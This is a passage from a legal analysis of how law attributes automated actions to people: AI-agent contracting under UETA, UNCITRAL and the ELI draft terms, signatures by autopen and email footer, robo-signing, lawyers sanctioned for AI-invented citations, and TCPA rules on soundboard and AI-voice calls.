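The Act's drafters assumed that a program could act only within the limits of its preset programming, but they thought it conceivable that, within the Act's useful life, artificial intelligence would allow programs "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". In that case, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new abilities. They did not say what should follow, so a court could take their comment as permission to keep such programs within the definition, with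 their users still bound, or as a hint that a program able to write its own instructions is more than a tool.

Deborah DeMott, the reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, would keep treating agentic software as a tool. In a forthcoming article that Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, DeMott calls such software an "instrumentality" that a developer makes and a user puts to work, and denies that it is the legal agent of either. Mik concludes that the software's capacity to operate independently is legally irrelevant. If that is right, the 2026 office chair example is no different in principle from the 1999 widget example.

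Congress was more cautious than the state drafters. E-SIGN bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, so a court has to look to state law, usually UETA § 9. New York has its own statute on electronic records instead of UETA, so a court there would have to rely more on the common law.

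### Typing errors and software errors

UETA's rules on errors, in § 10, are more useful to people who mistype than to people whose software goes wrong. Suppose the manager is ordering for herself on the shop's website and types 400 chairs instead of 40. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can avoid the order, provided she promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return whatever it has sent, and has not used or benefited from the chairs. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms, but it can easily prevent the problem by asking her to review and confirm the order.

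If her AI agent turns 40 into 400, no individual has made an error in dealing with the shop's software, so this right does not apply. The firm may still be able to avoid the order if it and the shop agreed on a security procedure for catching transmission errors, such as repeating every quantity back. A party that followed the procedure can avoid an erroneous order if the other party did not follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. Otherwise, the firm has to rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. American courts are reluctant to let a party out of a contract over its own mistake, but they are more willing if the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

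### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, written by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), has no force in a state until that state enacts it. UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by it. Under the model law, a message is a person's own if it came from a system that the person, or someone on their behalf, had programmed to operate automatically. This wording applies awkwardly to a firm that subscribes to another company's AI agent.

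In July 2024 the Commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that earlier texts were based on the assumption that the parties programmed or operated their own systems. The Model Law also covers parties who use a third party's system and have little control over how it works.

Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" makes the test what the system can do alone, which guards against the argument that a system stops being automated as soon as a human oversees it. An AI agent that can complete an order by itself is therefore an automated system even while a manager is reading the log, and probably even if the firm has set it to wait for her approval. The American definitions depend on whether an individual reviewed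 the particular action, so they leave more room for argument.

The drafters also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they did not want to imply that software has a will of its own. They expressly included systems that may give different outputs for the same input, which covers today's AI agents.

Article 5 bars anyone from denying effect to a contract or an action solely because no human reviewed it. The article does not override a law or an agreement that requires human involvement. If the terms of the firm's grant require a named employee to decide on every purchase, the firm cannot use article 5 to avoid those terms. UNCITRAL also chose not to prescribe how an automated system might satisfy such a requirement. Article 10 adds that a party who breaks a rule is not excused solely because it used an automated system. Milton Packin's argument about his cruise control, which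 failed in New Jersey, would also have failed under article 10.

Under Article 7, an action is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, whether in a contract between them or in the rules of a platform both have joined. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court may not refuse to attribute it solely because the outcome was unexpected. Other law determines the consequences, including liability.

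The "person who uses the system" is the one with the strongest link to the action, and a court is to judge that link objectively. The relevant factors in the guide include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself, and who benefited. A court can also consider the nature and purpose of the contract, trade usage and the parties' past practice. The user need not know in detail what the system did, and the user's actual state of mind does not matter.

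Under these factors, the firm is clearly the user of its chair-buying agent because it put the agent to work, set its limits and gets the chairs. This is true even if a developer trained the model and runs it on the developer's servers. The user could be harder to identify when an online marketplace offers its customers a shopping assistant, if the marketplace controls the assistant's settings and earns a commission on its purchases.

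The manager operates the software, but a person can use a system on someone else's behalf, so the guide leaves the question of whether she or her employer is the user to agency law. A court could attribute the order to the manager and then treat the firm as bound by it, since she has authority to buy furniture. She would be the firm's legal agent, using the software in that role.

An unexpected outcome does not defeat attribution, because article 7 only links the order to a person instead of the machine. It does not decide whether the deal must stand. If surprise were enough to prevent attribution, unpredictable software would regularly place orders attributable to nobody. UNCITRAL leaves complaints about surprising orders to contract law, including the rules on mistake. The drafters considered adding a rule on what a user intends or knows when software acts, perhaps based on how the system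 was designed and put into operation. They left that question to judges, some of whom had already faced it in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore dispute over trades between algorithms.

A state can also choose to enact article 8, which protects the user from some unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. This rule covers faulty programming, transmission errors and outside interference, as well as software that works as designed but produces a surprising result. The parties can agree to different terms.

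### Four hundred chairs instead of forty

Suppose a manager at a firm tells its AI agent to buy 40 chairs from a shop at $150 each, and the agent orders 400. The order costs $60,000 instead of $6,000. The firm and the shop have never agreed on how to treat automated orders.

Under article 7, the order is the firm's because the firm was using the agent to buy chairs. In a state that has left out article 8, the firm's only recourse is ordinary contract law.

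In a state that has adopted article 8, a judge would ask what the firm could reasonably have expected, given the kind of purchase, the parties' past dealings and the information the firm had about its software. A clear instruction and a long record of correct orders would help the firm. Its case would be weaker if the agent had ordered too many desks in May, or if the developer had warned about such errors in plain language. According to the guide, technical information may not count for much if a user could not readily understand it.

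The manager's supervision matters here, although it made no difference to attribution. If she confirmed a basket of 400 chairs, the firm can hardly claim that it could not have expected the order. The same is true if she directed the agent live and typed the extra zero herself. If the order came from her standing instruction, and somebody had accidentally pasted the staff list ten times, the shop would argue that a rule with no limit on quantity was bound to go wrong eventually, which seems a fair point but not a conclusive one.

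If she was monitoring the agent, the ten minutes she had to cancel may not count against the firm on this issue. Under the guide, the judge should consider what the firm could have expected when the system acted, and she had no log entry to read until then. Her failure to cancel could still matter under other rules, for instance if she read the entry and let the delivery go ahead.

The firm also has to show that the shop knew or should have realised that something was wrong with the order. A local shop that has sold the firm three chairs at a time for years, and knows that the firm has 40 employees, should probably have realised. A large supplier that ships hundreds of chairs to offices every day may see nothing strange in the order. In that case article 8 does not apply, and the firm owes $60,000 however careful it was, unless some other rule of contract law helps it. The Model Law does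 not affect any claim the firm may have against the developer.

The shop's side of the sale may be automated too. The manager might have told a salesperson by phone that she was furnishing 40 desks, and the shop's software might later have accepted the order for 400 without anyone checking it. Article 8 depends on what the shop knew or ought to have known, but the Model Law has no rule for deciding what a business knew when it left the sale to software. The reasoning in *Bockhorst* would attribute the salesperson's knowledge to the shop. A seller that fails to pass information on to its own computer should probably fare no better than State Farm did.

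Even if the firm escapes the order for 400 chairs, it does not automatically get its 40, because national law determines whether a smaller contract survives. According to the guide, a party can use article 8 to deny that there is a contract at all, or only that the contract contains a particular term. The article does not specify which party has the burden of proof.

### The European Law Institute's rules and draft terms

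The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of lawyers and scholars, has worked on consumers and businesses separately. In 2025 it adopted its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which it offers as a model for legislation. These rules are broader than UNCITRAL's, covering both the effects of using a digital assistant to make contracts and the contract under which a supplier provides the assistant to the consumer. Including the supply contract makes sense because a consumer who has to pay for an assistant's bad purchase may well want the money back from the supplier.

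The EU's Digital Fairness Act, which is still a proposal, may also cover these assistants. The European Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026 to replace existing EU law on unfair commercial practices, and AI agents are one of its targets according to the headline of Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

Businesses can settle much of this by contract without waiting for legislators. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms that two companies could put into a framework agreement, or a platform into its rules for users. UNCITRAL is collaborating on the project. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the ELI has not approved.

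The draft starts from the rule that whoever uses an automated system bears the legal effects of its actions. It then offers four options for dealing with unexpected actions, which would apply to the 400 chairs as follows.

| Option | What the firm can do about the order | If the firm says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Treat itself as not bound | It is still not bound |
| B | Object promptly and ask the shop to review the order with it; the two may agree to drop it | It is bound |
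| C | Promptly reject the order, or promptly accept it | The draft has no clear answer |
| D | Promptly reject the order | It is bound |

Options A, C and D favour the firm more than article 8 does, because what the shop knew is irrelevant. Their effect depends heavily on what counts as unexpected, for which the draft has three alternative definitions. An action might be unexpected because it falls outside limits in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it deviates from the user's settings. Under the last definition, the firm could disown the 400 chairs just because the manager's instruction was for 40, even though the shop never saw that instruction. Treating software as a legal agent had the same drawback. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner reduce the danger with another term, in which each party promises that its settings match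 the limits in the contract.

Option C also leaves the shop exposed to price changes. If the price of office chairs jumps overnight, the firm can accept the order and resell the surplus, and if the price falls, it can reject the order. Desai and Riedl had warned that principals would behave this way if the law always favoured them. The firm's choice is limited only by its duty to give prompt notice, so a well-advised shop would probably refuse the option or insist on a deadline measured in hours.

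Option D gives the firm a good reason to supervise its software, because a firm that has asked nobody to read the log will miss the deadline for rejecting the order and will have to pay. The contract can still be valid without supervision, since under another draft term the parties agree not to challenge an order solely because no authorised human supervised it.

The companies can also list the systems that each may use. One version of the terms is deliberately harsh on a party that uses an unlisted system. That party bears the effects of the system's actions, must compensate the other side for any loss, and can lose the right to call an outcome unexpected.

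These terms bind only the parties who agree to them. Where the Model Law is in force, they would generally override its rules, because article 7 gives priority to an agreed procedure and article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise.

### Which states have enacted the Model Law

There is no recorded enactment of the 2024 Model Law. UNCITRAL's status overview of its conventions and model laws, published on 1 September 2026, has no column for automated contracting (UNCITRAL 2026), though a state might have borrowed from the text without appearing there. Two years is a short time for a model law to be enacted, and for now article 7 is mainly useful as a careful statement of what a legislature could enact.

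Mauritius has modernised its law on automated contracts without adopting the new rules. In May, the Parliament of Mauritius provided in *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) that a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed each action of an "automated message system". The term comes from a 2005 UN convention. Its definition covers a system that acts without a person's review or intervention "each time", and does not include the word "necessary". A system would therefore still qualify if a manager checked an occasional order, but might not if the manager checked every order.

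The Act also gives people a right to withdraw a typing error, much like the one in UETA, and deletes the old definition of "electronic agent". It does not add a rule on attribution or a way out of the contract for unexpected actions. In a dispute over 400 unwanted chairs, a Mauritian court therefore could not treat the contract as invalid merely because no human had reviewed it, but would have to rely on other law to decide whose order it was. The Act comes into force only when the government proclaims it.

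More countries may follow UNCITRAL's text through the Commonwealth, which adopted its own Model Law on Digital Trade in September 2025. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the model law is meant to help member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the one on automated contracting. Canada, a Commonwealth member, has adopted no UNCITRAL model law on electronic commerce since the 1996 one.

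UNCITRAL's secretariat is preparing to merge the commission's texts on electronic commerce into one. In a note of May 2026, the secretariat (UNCITRAL, 2026) included both the attribution rule and the exception for unexpected actions in a draft of the combined text. It also raised the possibility of applying the attribution rule outside contracts, in a law that would cover dealings such as those between traders and customs authorities. A customs declaration that an AI agent filed for a firm could then be the firm's own by default, just as its order for chairs would be.

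## Signatures placed by clerks, machines and software, 2005 to 2026

UETA and E-SIGN let a typed name or a click serve as a signature in most American transactions. Long before those statutes, courts accepted signatures that the signer had not personally written.

### The president and the autopen

An autopen is a machine that writes a copy of a person's signature. Under the US Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it", but the president may be away from Washington when a bill must take effect at once, for instance to prevent a government shutdown. In a 2005 opinion on whether presidents must sign bills by hand, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the president may direct a subordinate to sign the bill by autopen.

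The office relied on a common-law rule called the "principle of signatures", under which a signature belongs to the person it names if that person authorised somebody else to make it. An English chief justice held in 1701 that a man could orally authorise another to sign his name on a bill of exchange, a forerunner of the cheque, with the same effect as signing it himself. In 1908 the Missouri Supreme Court held that the mayor of Kansas City, whose charter used nearly the same words as the Constitution, could approve an ordinance by having his secretary sign it in his presence.

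Stamps raised little extra difficulty. In 1824, Attorney General William Wirt advised that the Secretary of the Treasury, whom illness had left unable to write normally, could use a stamp, provided he kept it in his own possession and either applied it himself or had someone apply it in front of him. Wirt also assumed that the secretary could see well enough to notice if anyone swapped the paper. These conditions came close to live direction. By 1917 the Justice Department no longer required the signer to be present. It advised that the Farm Loan Commissioner could have a government bureau engrave his signature on bonds that he identified by number, so long as the signature was "his own conscious and deliberate act".

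The Office of Legal Counsel took the same approach to bills. It reasoned that the old cases required presence because it gave people control over what others did in their name, and that a specific authorisation can replace presence. In May 2011, President Obama signed a bill by autopen from France. *In sum, the President's use of the auto-pen* (Blackman, 2011), however, quotes an article concluding that a signature made outside the president's presence is unconstitutional, even if a person makes it.

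The office insisted that the president may delegate the signing of a bill but not the decision to approve it. It quoted an 1855 attorney general who had compared approving a bill to a senator's vote, which nobody else can cast. This is a human-act requirement that applies to the decision to approve. An autopen signature, however accurate, would therefore be invalid on a bill the president had never considered.

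The distinction makes records important, because the signature looks the same either way. In 1954 the office had advised that the president could handle US marshals' commissions in blocks by signing one memorandum for each block. As a precaution, each memorandum was to name every appointee.

### President Biden's clemency

Joe Biden granted clemency to 4,245 people, more than any other president, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). More than 95 percent of the grants came in his last three and a half months in office, and an autopen signed many of them. Axios reported that in March 2025 President Trump declared some of the pardons "VOID" because they were "done by Autopen". These included pardons for members of the House committee that had investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

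The use of an autopen is, by itself, a weak reason to call Biden's pardons void. The Justice Department had accepted a copied signature on pardons as early as 1929, according to PolitiFact's *Are Biden pardons void because he used an autopen*. A federal appeals court said in 2024 that nothing in the Constitution requires clemency to be in writing. The more serious allegation is that Biden did not make the decisions himself.

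In a staff report in October 2025, the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee accused senior aides of exercising presidential authority without Biden's direct authorisation and concealing his mental decline (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency*, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *Biden staffers exercised presidential powers without authorization, House GOP Oversight report finds* reports that the committee found 32 of 51 clemency warrants carried digital copies of his signature with no record from the time linking him to the decision. The committee declared autopen actions void unless there was evidence that Biden had taken them.

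Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, point out that the majority gave no concrete example of a policy enacted without Biden's knowledge. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) reply that none of the 14 former officials and aides who testified supported the claim. Biden himself told the New York Times, "I made every decision." The aides were defending their own conduct, so their testimony isn't conclusive. But a missing record is weak evidence that nobody made a decision, and the common law let people authorise most signatures orally.

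Biden gave his clemency decisions orally to close advisers, and aides wrote accounts of them known as "blurbs", according to NewsNation's summary of emails that the Times obtained. Stefanie Feldman, the staff secretary, asked for these accounts before she would authorise the use of the autopen. Axios reported that on 7 January 2025 she asked when Biden had approved an executive order.

The record is less clear for the last-day pardons of Biden's family. At 10:31 p.m. on 19 January, an email from the account of Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, approved the use of the autopen for "all the following pardons". An aide, Rosa Po, wrote and sent it with Zients's spoken permission, according to a person close to him. The principle of signatures can cover both Po signing for Zients and the autopen signing for Biden, but the email is direct evidence only that Zients approved. The evidence that Biden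 approved depends on what people remember of earlier conversations.

### Approving a category of people

For the largest groups, Biden approved the standards for choosing people rather than each name, according to Good Morning America's account of the Times interview. Ed Martin, the Justice Department's pardon attorney under Trump, treated this as close to an admission that some of the commutations were invalid, since only the president can grant them. In a letter published by KVIA, a Texas television station, he also said he had seen no evidence that Biden personally authorised the autopen pardons of several prominent people.

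Martin's argument is strongest where the standard left staff something to judge. Biden gave the example of people already in home confinement, whom a clerk can check against a list. On 17 January he commuted 2,490 sentences for what he called "nonviolent drug offenses", which is harder to check. Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior Justice Department lawyer, wrote the next day that the description was "untrue, or at least misleading". One recipient had pleaded guilty to charges connected with the killing of a woman and her two-year-old daughter. Weinsheimer had "no idea" whether Biden knew this. Department officials were also left trying to interpret and correct some of the grants, according to *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026).

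Still, a president can make a decision about a class. The committee's Democrats note that Trump pardoned over 1,500 people convicted over the Capitol attack as a category, saying that examining each case would be "very, very cumbersome". If that was a personal decision, a president need not know every name. The better question seems to be whether the president decided who would benefit or left that to aides. A memorandum like the one from 1954, with its list of names, would have made this clear in Biden's case and required only a few more signatures. Biden said he used the autopen because so many people were involved, but Axios found that each large group required only a few documents.

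### What the declarations changed

On 28 November 2025 House Oversight Committee chairman Comer applauded Trump's announcement that Biden's autopen-signed executive actions were terminated (*Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump's Termination of Biden Executive Actions*, 2025). Whether an autopen signature is valid hardly matters for executive orders, because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders however they were signed. For pardons, by contrast, PolitiFact quotes an 1869 federal ruling that "when a pardon is complete, there is no power to revoke it". Legal experts told PolitiFact that a social media post could not undo a pardon, and that the government would have to rearrest or prosecute a pardoned person, who could then sue.

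No court appears to have ruled on whether any of Biden's autopen pardons is valid. Federal prosecutors dropped a criminal investigation because they could not find a legal basis for it, a source told CBS News (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in charge, said she could not comment on "ongoing investigations" (CNN, 2026). In July 2026 Trump said he doubted the autopen pardon of Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, but would not challenge it (Charles, 2026, *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon*). His decision removes one of the likelier test cases for these pardons.

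### An email footer and an unread form

The signer of a private contract has to do much less. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English judge had to decide whether solicitors had settled a dispute over land near Lake Windermere by email. The settlement included a sale of land, for which English law requires a signed document. The seller's solicitor had ended his email with "Many thanks", and his email program had added his name and job title below. The seller argued that an automatic footer was not a signature.

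The judge held that the footer was a signature, even though it had been set up long before the deal. Somebody had set it up deliberately, the solicitor knew that the program would add it, and his "Many thanks" suggested that he meant his name to follow.

New York's highest court had ruled the other way in 1996, holding that the sender's name a fax machine prints across the top of each page was not a signature. Towle's 2001 article on American law, *E-Signatures*, explains that the critical question is intent. Any symbol, even a letterhead, can be a signature if a person adopts it to authenticate the document. But a fax machine prints the sender's name on everything, including papers that nobody means to sign.

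An email that an AI agent writes and sends under its user's footer falls between these cases. The user knows about the footer, as the solicitor did, but the solicitor also wrote the message. Even so, an English court could well treat the footer as the user's signature if the user had set the agent to conclude deals by email.

A signer also doesn't have to read a document to be bound by it. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), L'Estrange bought a cigarette vending machine for her café and signed an order form without reading the small print, which excluded the seller's liability. The machine soon jammed. On appeal, two judges of the English High Court held that she was bound by the form, and one of them called it "wholly immaterial" whether she had read it. Francis Thornton was not bound by the small print on his car park ticket, partly because he had signed nothing, so the company had to show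 that it had given him fair notice.

American courts express much the same rule as a "duty to read". It has exceptions, such as fraud or misrepresentation, and legislators have since restricted many of the terms that businesses can impose this way. The rule protects the other party, who can see the signature but not how carefully anyone read the page. A manager who presses "confirm" without looking has therefore usually bound her firm just as much as one who checked the order.

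### Bank employees who swore to what they had not checked

Jeffrey Stephan signed his own name by hand, and his signatures caused far more trouble than the email footer. He worked for GMAC Mortgage, an American lender that also handled foreclosures for other owners of loans. His job included signing affidavits, sworn statements that courts accept as evidence, in which he swore that he personally knew the facts of each borrower's debt.

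In depositions in 2009 and 2010, Stephan testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, or about one per minute of full-time work. He checked some of the figures against a computer screen but did not read the rest, and he did not sign in front of the notary who certified that he had. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing", and employees at other large lenders were doing it too.

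One of the affidavits had helped Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, win a foreclosure judgment against Nicolle Bradbury of Maine without a trial. After Stephan's testimony, the judge set the judgment aside and ordered Fannie Mae to pay her legal costs. A court that decides a case on an affidavit, without hearing a witness, relies on someone having checked the facts. Lenders protested that most of the borrowers had stopped paying, which was probably true but didn't address whether anyone had checked. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

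A company called DocX had employees sign mortgage papers in each other's names. Some of the named signers had agreed to this, which might have made the signatures legally theirs, but notaries then falsely certified that they had watched the named person sign. DocX's founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to fraud and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013.

### Lawyers who sign what AI wrote

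Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every written motion filed for a client. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The lawyer certifies only a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This is less demanding than Stephan's affidavits, because a lawyer who inquires reasonably can be wrong without violating the rule. But in 1989 the Supreme Court described the signer's duty to check a filing as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", which leaves the signer little room to blame the person or software that wrote the draft.

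Language models can invent court decisions with plausible names and citations, and lawyers have been citing them in court filings since at least 2023. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming lawsuit over a hoverboard fire, three lawyers put their names to a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Rudwin Ayala had drafted it with his firm's own AI tool. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The other two had not read the motion, and the judge fined them $1,000 each. Their failure to read it violated Rule 11, whereas under *L'Estrange* a signer who fails to read a document is merely bound by it.

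A federal judge in Kansas took a similar view in *Lexos Media v. Overstock* (2026), a patent case. She imposed $12,000 in fines, including $5,000 on the lawyer who had used ChatGPT and most of the rest on colleagues who had signed the briefs without checking his citations.

Courts that do not apply Rule 11 have reached similar results under other powers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 and warned that no filing should contain a citation the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each. These fines are small compared with the cost of litigation. In 2025, an Alabama federal judge concluded that fines were not working and instead disqualified three lawyers from the case.

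None of these judges objected to the use of AI for drafting. The filings were clearly the lawyers' own, even though the lawyers had not checked them. The judges imposed the sanctions for fault.

### Adopting a text and certifying that one has checked it

Towle lists several purposes a signature can serve, including declaring that the signer means to be bound and showing that the signer knows the contents. The document and its legal setting determine which of these matter. A signature on a contract, an order form or an email agreeing to a sale adopts the text. A signature on an affidavit or a court filing also certifies that the signer knows or has checked something. A president's signature on a bill adopts the text too, but only if the president personally decided to approve the bill.

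A machine can place any of these signatures if the rules for that document allow it. The Justice Department accepted the Farm Loan Commissioner's engraved signature of 1917, which appeared under a certificate, but only if he had satisfied himself that the certificate was true before the bonds went out.

Suppose the office manager lets her AI agent put her typed name on two documents. The first is the order for 40 chairs, and her permission is enough to make that signature valid, whether or not she reads the order. The second is a report to the body that funded the purchase, with the words "I personally decided on each of these purchases" above her name. Her permission makes that signature hers too, so the statement is also hers, and it is false unless she made those decisions before the agent signed.

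## Telephone calls where a person picks what a recorded voice says, 2009 to 2026

Under American telephone law, a call is a robocall if a recording speaks the words, even when a telemarketer listens to the whole call and chooses every reply. This is stricter than the rule for signatures, where a person's signature on an order is still theirs if a machine put it there.

### How a soundboard call works

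These calls use a technology called soundboard, or sometimes avatar. An actor records clips in advance, such as a greeting, a sales pitch and some likely questions. During the call, an operator listens to the customer and presses a key to play the clip that fits best. If no clip fits, the operator can break in and talk. An operator can also handle several calls at once by pressing a key for one customer while a clip plays to another.

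According to the D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the industry's trade association claimed that recordings give required disclaimers accurately, save call centres money, and let people whose accent or disability makes them hard to understand on the phone do the job.

This is live direction, since the operator chooses each step as it happens, although only from clips that somebody else wrote and recorded.

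### Why the law asks about the voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans calls to a home line "using an artificial or prerecorded voice to deliver a message" unless the person called has expressly agreed beforehand or an exception applies, such as the one for emergencies. A parallel provision covers mobile phones. Congress wrote in the Act that people consider automated and prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whatever their content.

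A salesperson who speaks in person must respect do-not-call lists but does not need this consent. The Act contains a human-act requirement, as some rules on official decisions do, because a call is exempt from the restriction only if a human voice delivers the message.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a separate Telemarketing Sales Rule, which since 2009 has required the customer's written agreement to any sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message". When it adopted this requirement, the FTC said that an unwanted call is far more intrusive "when there is no human being on the other end of the line". A soundboard call does have a person on the line, but the customer may never hear them.

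### The FTC staff change their minds

Shortly before the new requirement took effect, a soundboard company called Call Assistant asked FTC staff whether it applied to soundboard calls. The company said its operators heard every word the customer said and could interrupt a recording at any time. In September 2009 Lois Greisman, a senior FTC official, replied that the rule did not prohibit such calls. She wrote that ordinary robocalls turned the telephone into a one-way device for advertising, but that in these calls a live agent "controls the content and continuity of what is said".

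Greisman withdrew that advice in November 2016. Consumers had complained that the recordings did not answer their questions, that no live person stepped in when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. Staff had also learned that operators often handled several conversations at once.

The new letter gave two reasons. First, the 2009 advice had treated the recordings as a substitute for the operator's own voice, but nobody can use their own voice to hold separate conversations with several people at once. Second, soundboard calls plainly "deliver a prerecorded message", which is what the rule covers. The second reason applies even to an operator who gives one customer full attention, which the first reason alone might still have allowed. A trade group representative had told staff, however, that no call centre would buy the technology if operators had to handle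 one call at a time, because it only paid for itself if they could take more calls.

The Soundboard Association sued to stop the change and lost before a trial judge. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case in April 2018 without deciding whether soundboard calls are robocalls. Courts can generally review only an agency's final action, and the letter was informal staff advice that did not bind the commissioners. One of the three judges dissented. A year later, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*).

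### Robert Braver's phone call

A court did answer the question under the TCPA. In August 2016 Robert Braver answered his home phone to a recorded voice asking questions for a home security company. He asked which company was calling, and the voice asked whether he was a US citizen. He asked again, and it asked whether his home had at least two bedrooms. When he said he still did not understand what was wrong with the alarms in his neighbourhood, it replied "That's fine" and moved on to its "one last question".

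A computer had dialled Braver's number and passed the call to an operator in India working for Yodel Technologies, a firm that was finding potential customers for NorthStar Alarm Services. Yodel's operators had to follow a script that told them which buttons to press and in what order. Each call opened with a recording in which "Amy", "Joe" or "Billy" claimed to be a security adviser and asked whether the customer could hear.

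In *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services* (2019), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, the companies argued that a soundboard call plays several messages, whereas the Act refers to delivering "a message". The judge disagreed, writing that someone who is asked whether there was a thunderstorm yesterday will answer yes even if there were two.

The companies' better argument was that Congress had been worried about machines that cannot hold a conversation. An article in the National Law Review similarly read earlier official rulings to suggest that the restriction applies only to calls that are entirely prerecorded, with no human interaction. Consumer groups disagreed. In comments to the government on their behalf, Saunders (2019) stressed that the Act refers to a prerecorded voice, not a prerecorded message. A voice can be prerecorded even if a person assembles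 the message from snippets during the call. The judge also relied on the Act's text, which does not limit the restriction to calls without human involvement, and ruled for Braver and a class of about 240,000 other people.

Yodel asked the judge to reconsider, saying that many of its operators had held real conversations and offering evidence that they had handled one call at a time. The first of the FTC staff's two reasons had left this situation open. In November 2019 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma held that the quality of the conversation made no difference, because every call in the case had begun with a recording the customer had not agreed to. The violation was therefore complete before the operator could respond.

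The judge said he had not banned all uses of soundboard. In *Moser v. FCC* (1995), an appeals court had said that the Act permits a recorded message if a live speaker introduces it, but Yodel's operators had not introduced their recordings. The judge noted that having a live person press the button did not make the calls live.

### The telephone regulator agrees

NorthStar and Yodel had also petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA. Its Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau, rather than the commissioners, denied the petitions in December 2020 (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm*). The bureau held that a live agent who selects the recordings "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a recorded or artificial voice. It discussed only calls to homes, but the law firm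 Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) notes that the provision on mobile phones uses the same words.

### Why one click counted in the autodialer cases

Other companies had avoided the same Act's restrictions with much less human effort. The provision on mobile phones restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice and, separately, calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system". In 2003 the FCC described the basic function of such equipment as dialling numbers without human intervention, and companies designed systems that included some human intervention.

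One system, popular with debt collectors, used a "clicker agent", who clicked to launch each call but did not talk to anyone. If somebody answered, the software passed the call to a colleague. In *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery* (2016), a federal judge in Florida held that the click was enough human intervention to take the system outside the rule, and several other courts agreed.

A soundboard operator listened to the person being called and chose every sentence in response, while a clicker agent might know nothing about that person. Yet only the clicker agent's work changed the legal result, because the two restrictions apply to different steps in a call. "Automatic" describes the dialling, so a person who launches each call can show that the dialling was not automatic. "Prerecorded voice" describes what the customer hears, and an operator's choice of clip does not turn a recording into live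 speech. If a clicker agent launched a call and a soundboard operator then conducted it, the call would fall outside the first restriction but still violate the second.

This explains the results but doesn't make the clicker agent cases attractive. The people called would not have noticed the click, and it did little to protect them. The Supreme Court made the issue much less important in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which limited the definition of an autodialer to equipment that can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Most systems that call people from a customer list now fall outside that definition, whether or not anyone clicks. The Court also declined to make the Act depend on a judgment about how much automation is too much. The decision did not limit the Act's separate restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices.

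### AI voices

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the FCC unanimously ruled that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices. According to the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), these voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them".

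The commissioners adopted the reasoning of the 2020 soundboard ruling and refused to exempt "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". The law firm HWG (2024) reads their ruling as also covering software that listens to a customer and picks a recorded clip in reply. On that reading, replacing Yodel's operators with AI would not have changed the legal status of the calls.

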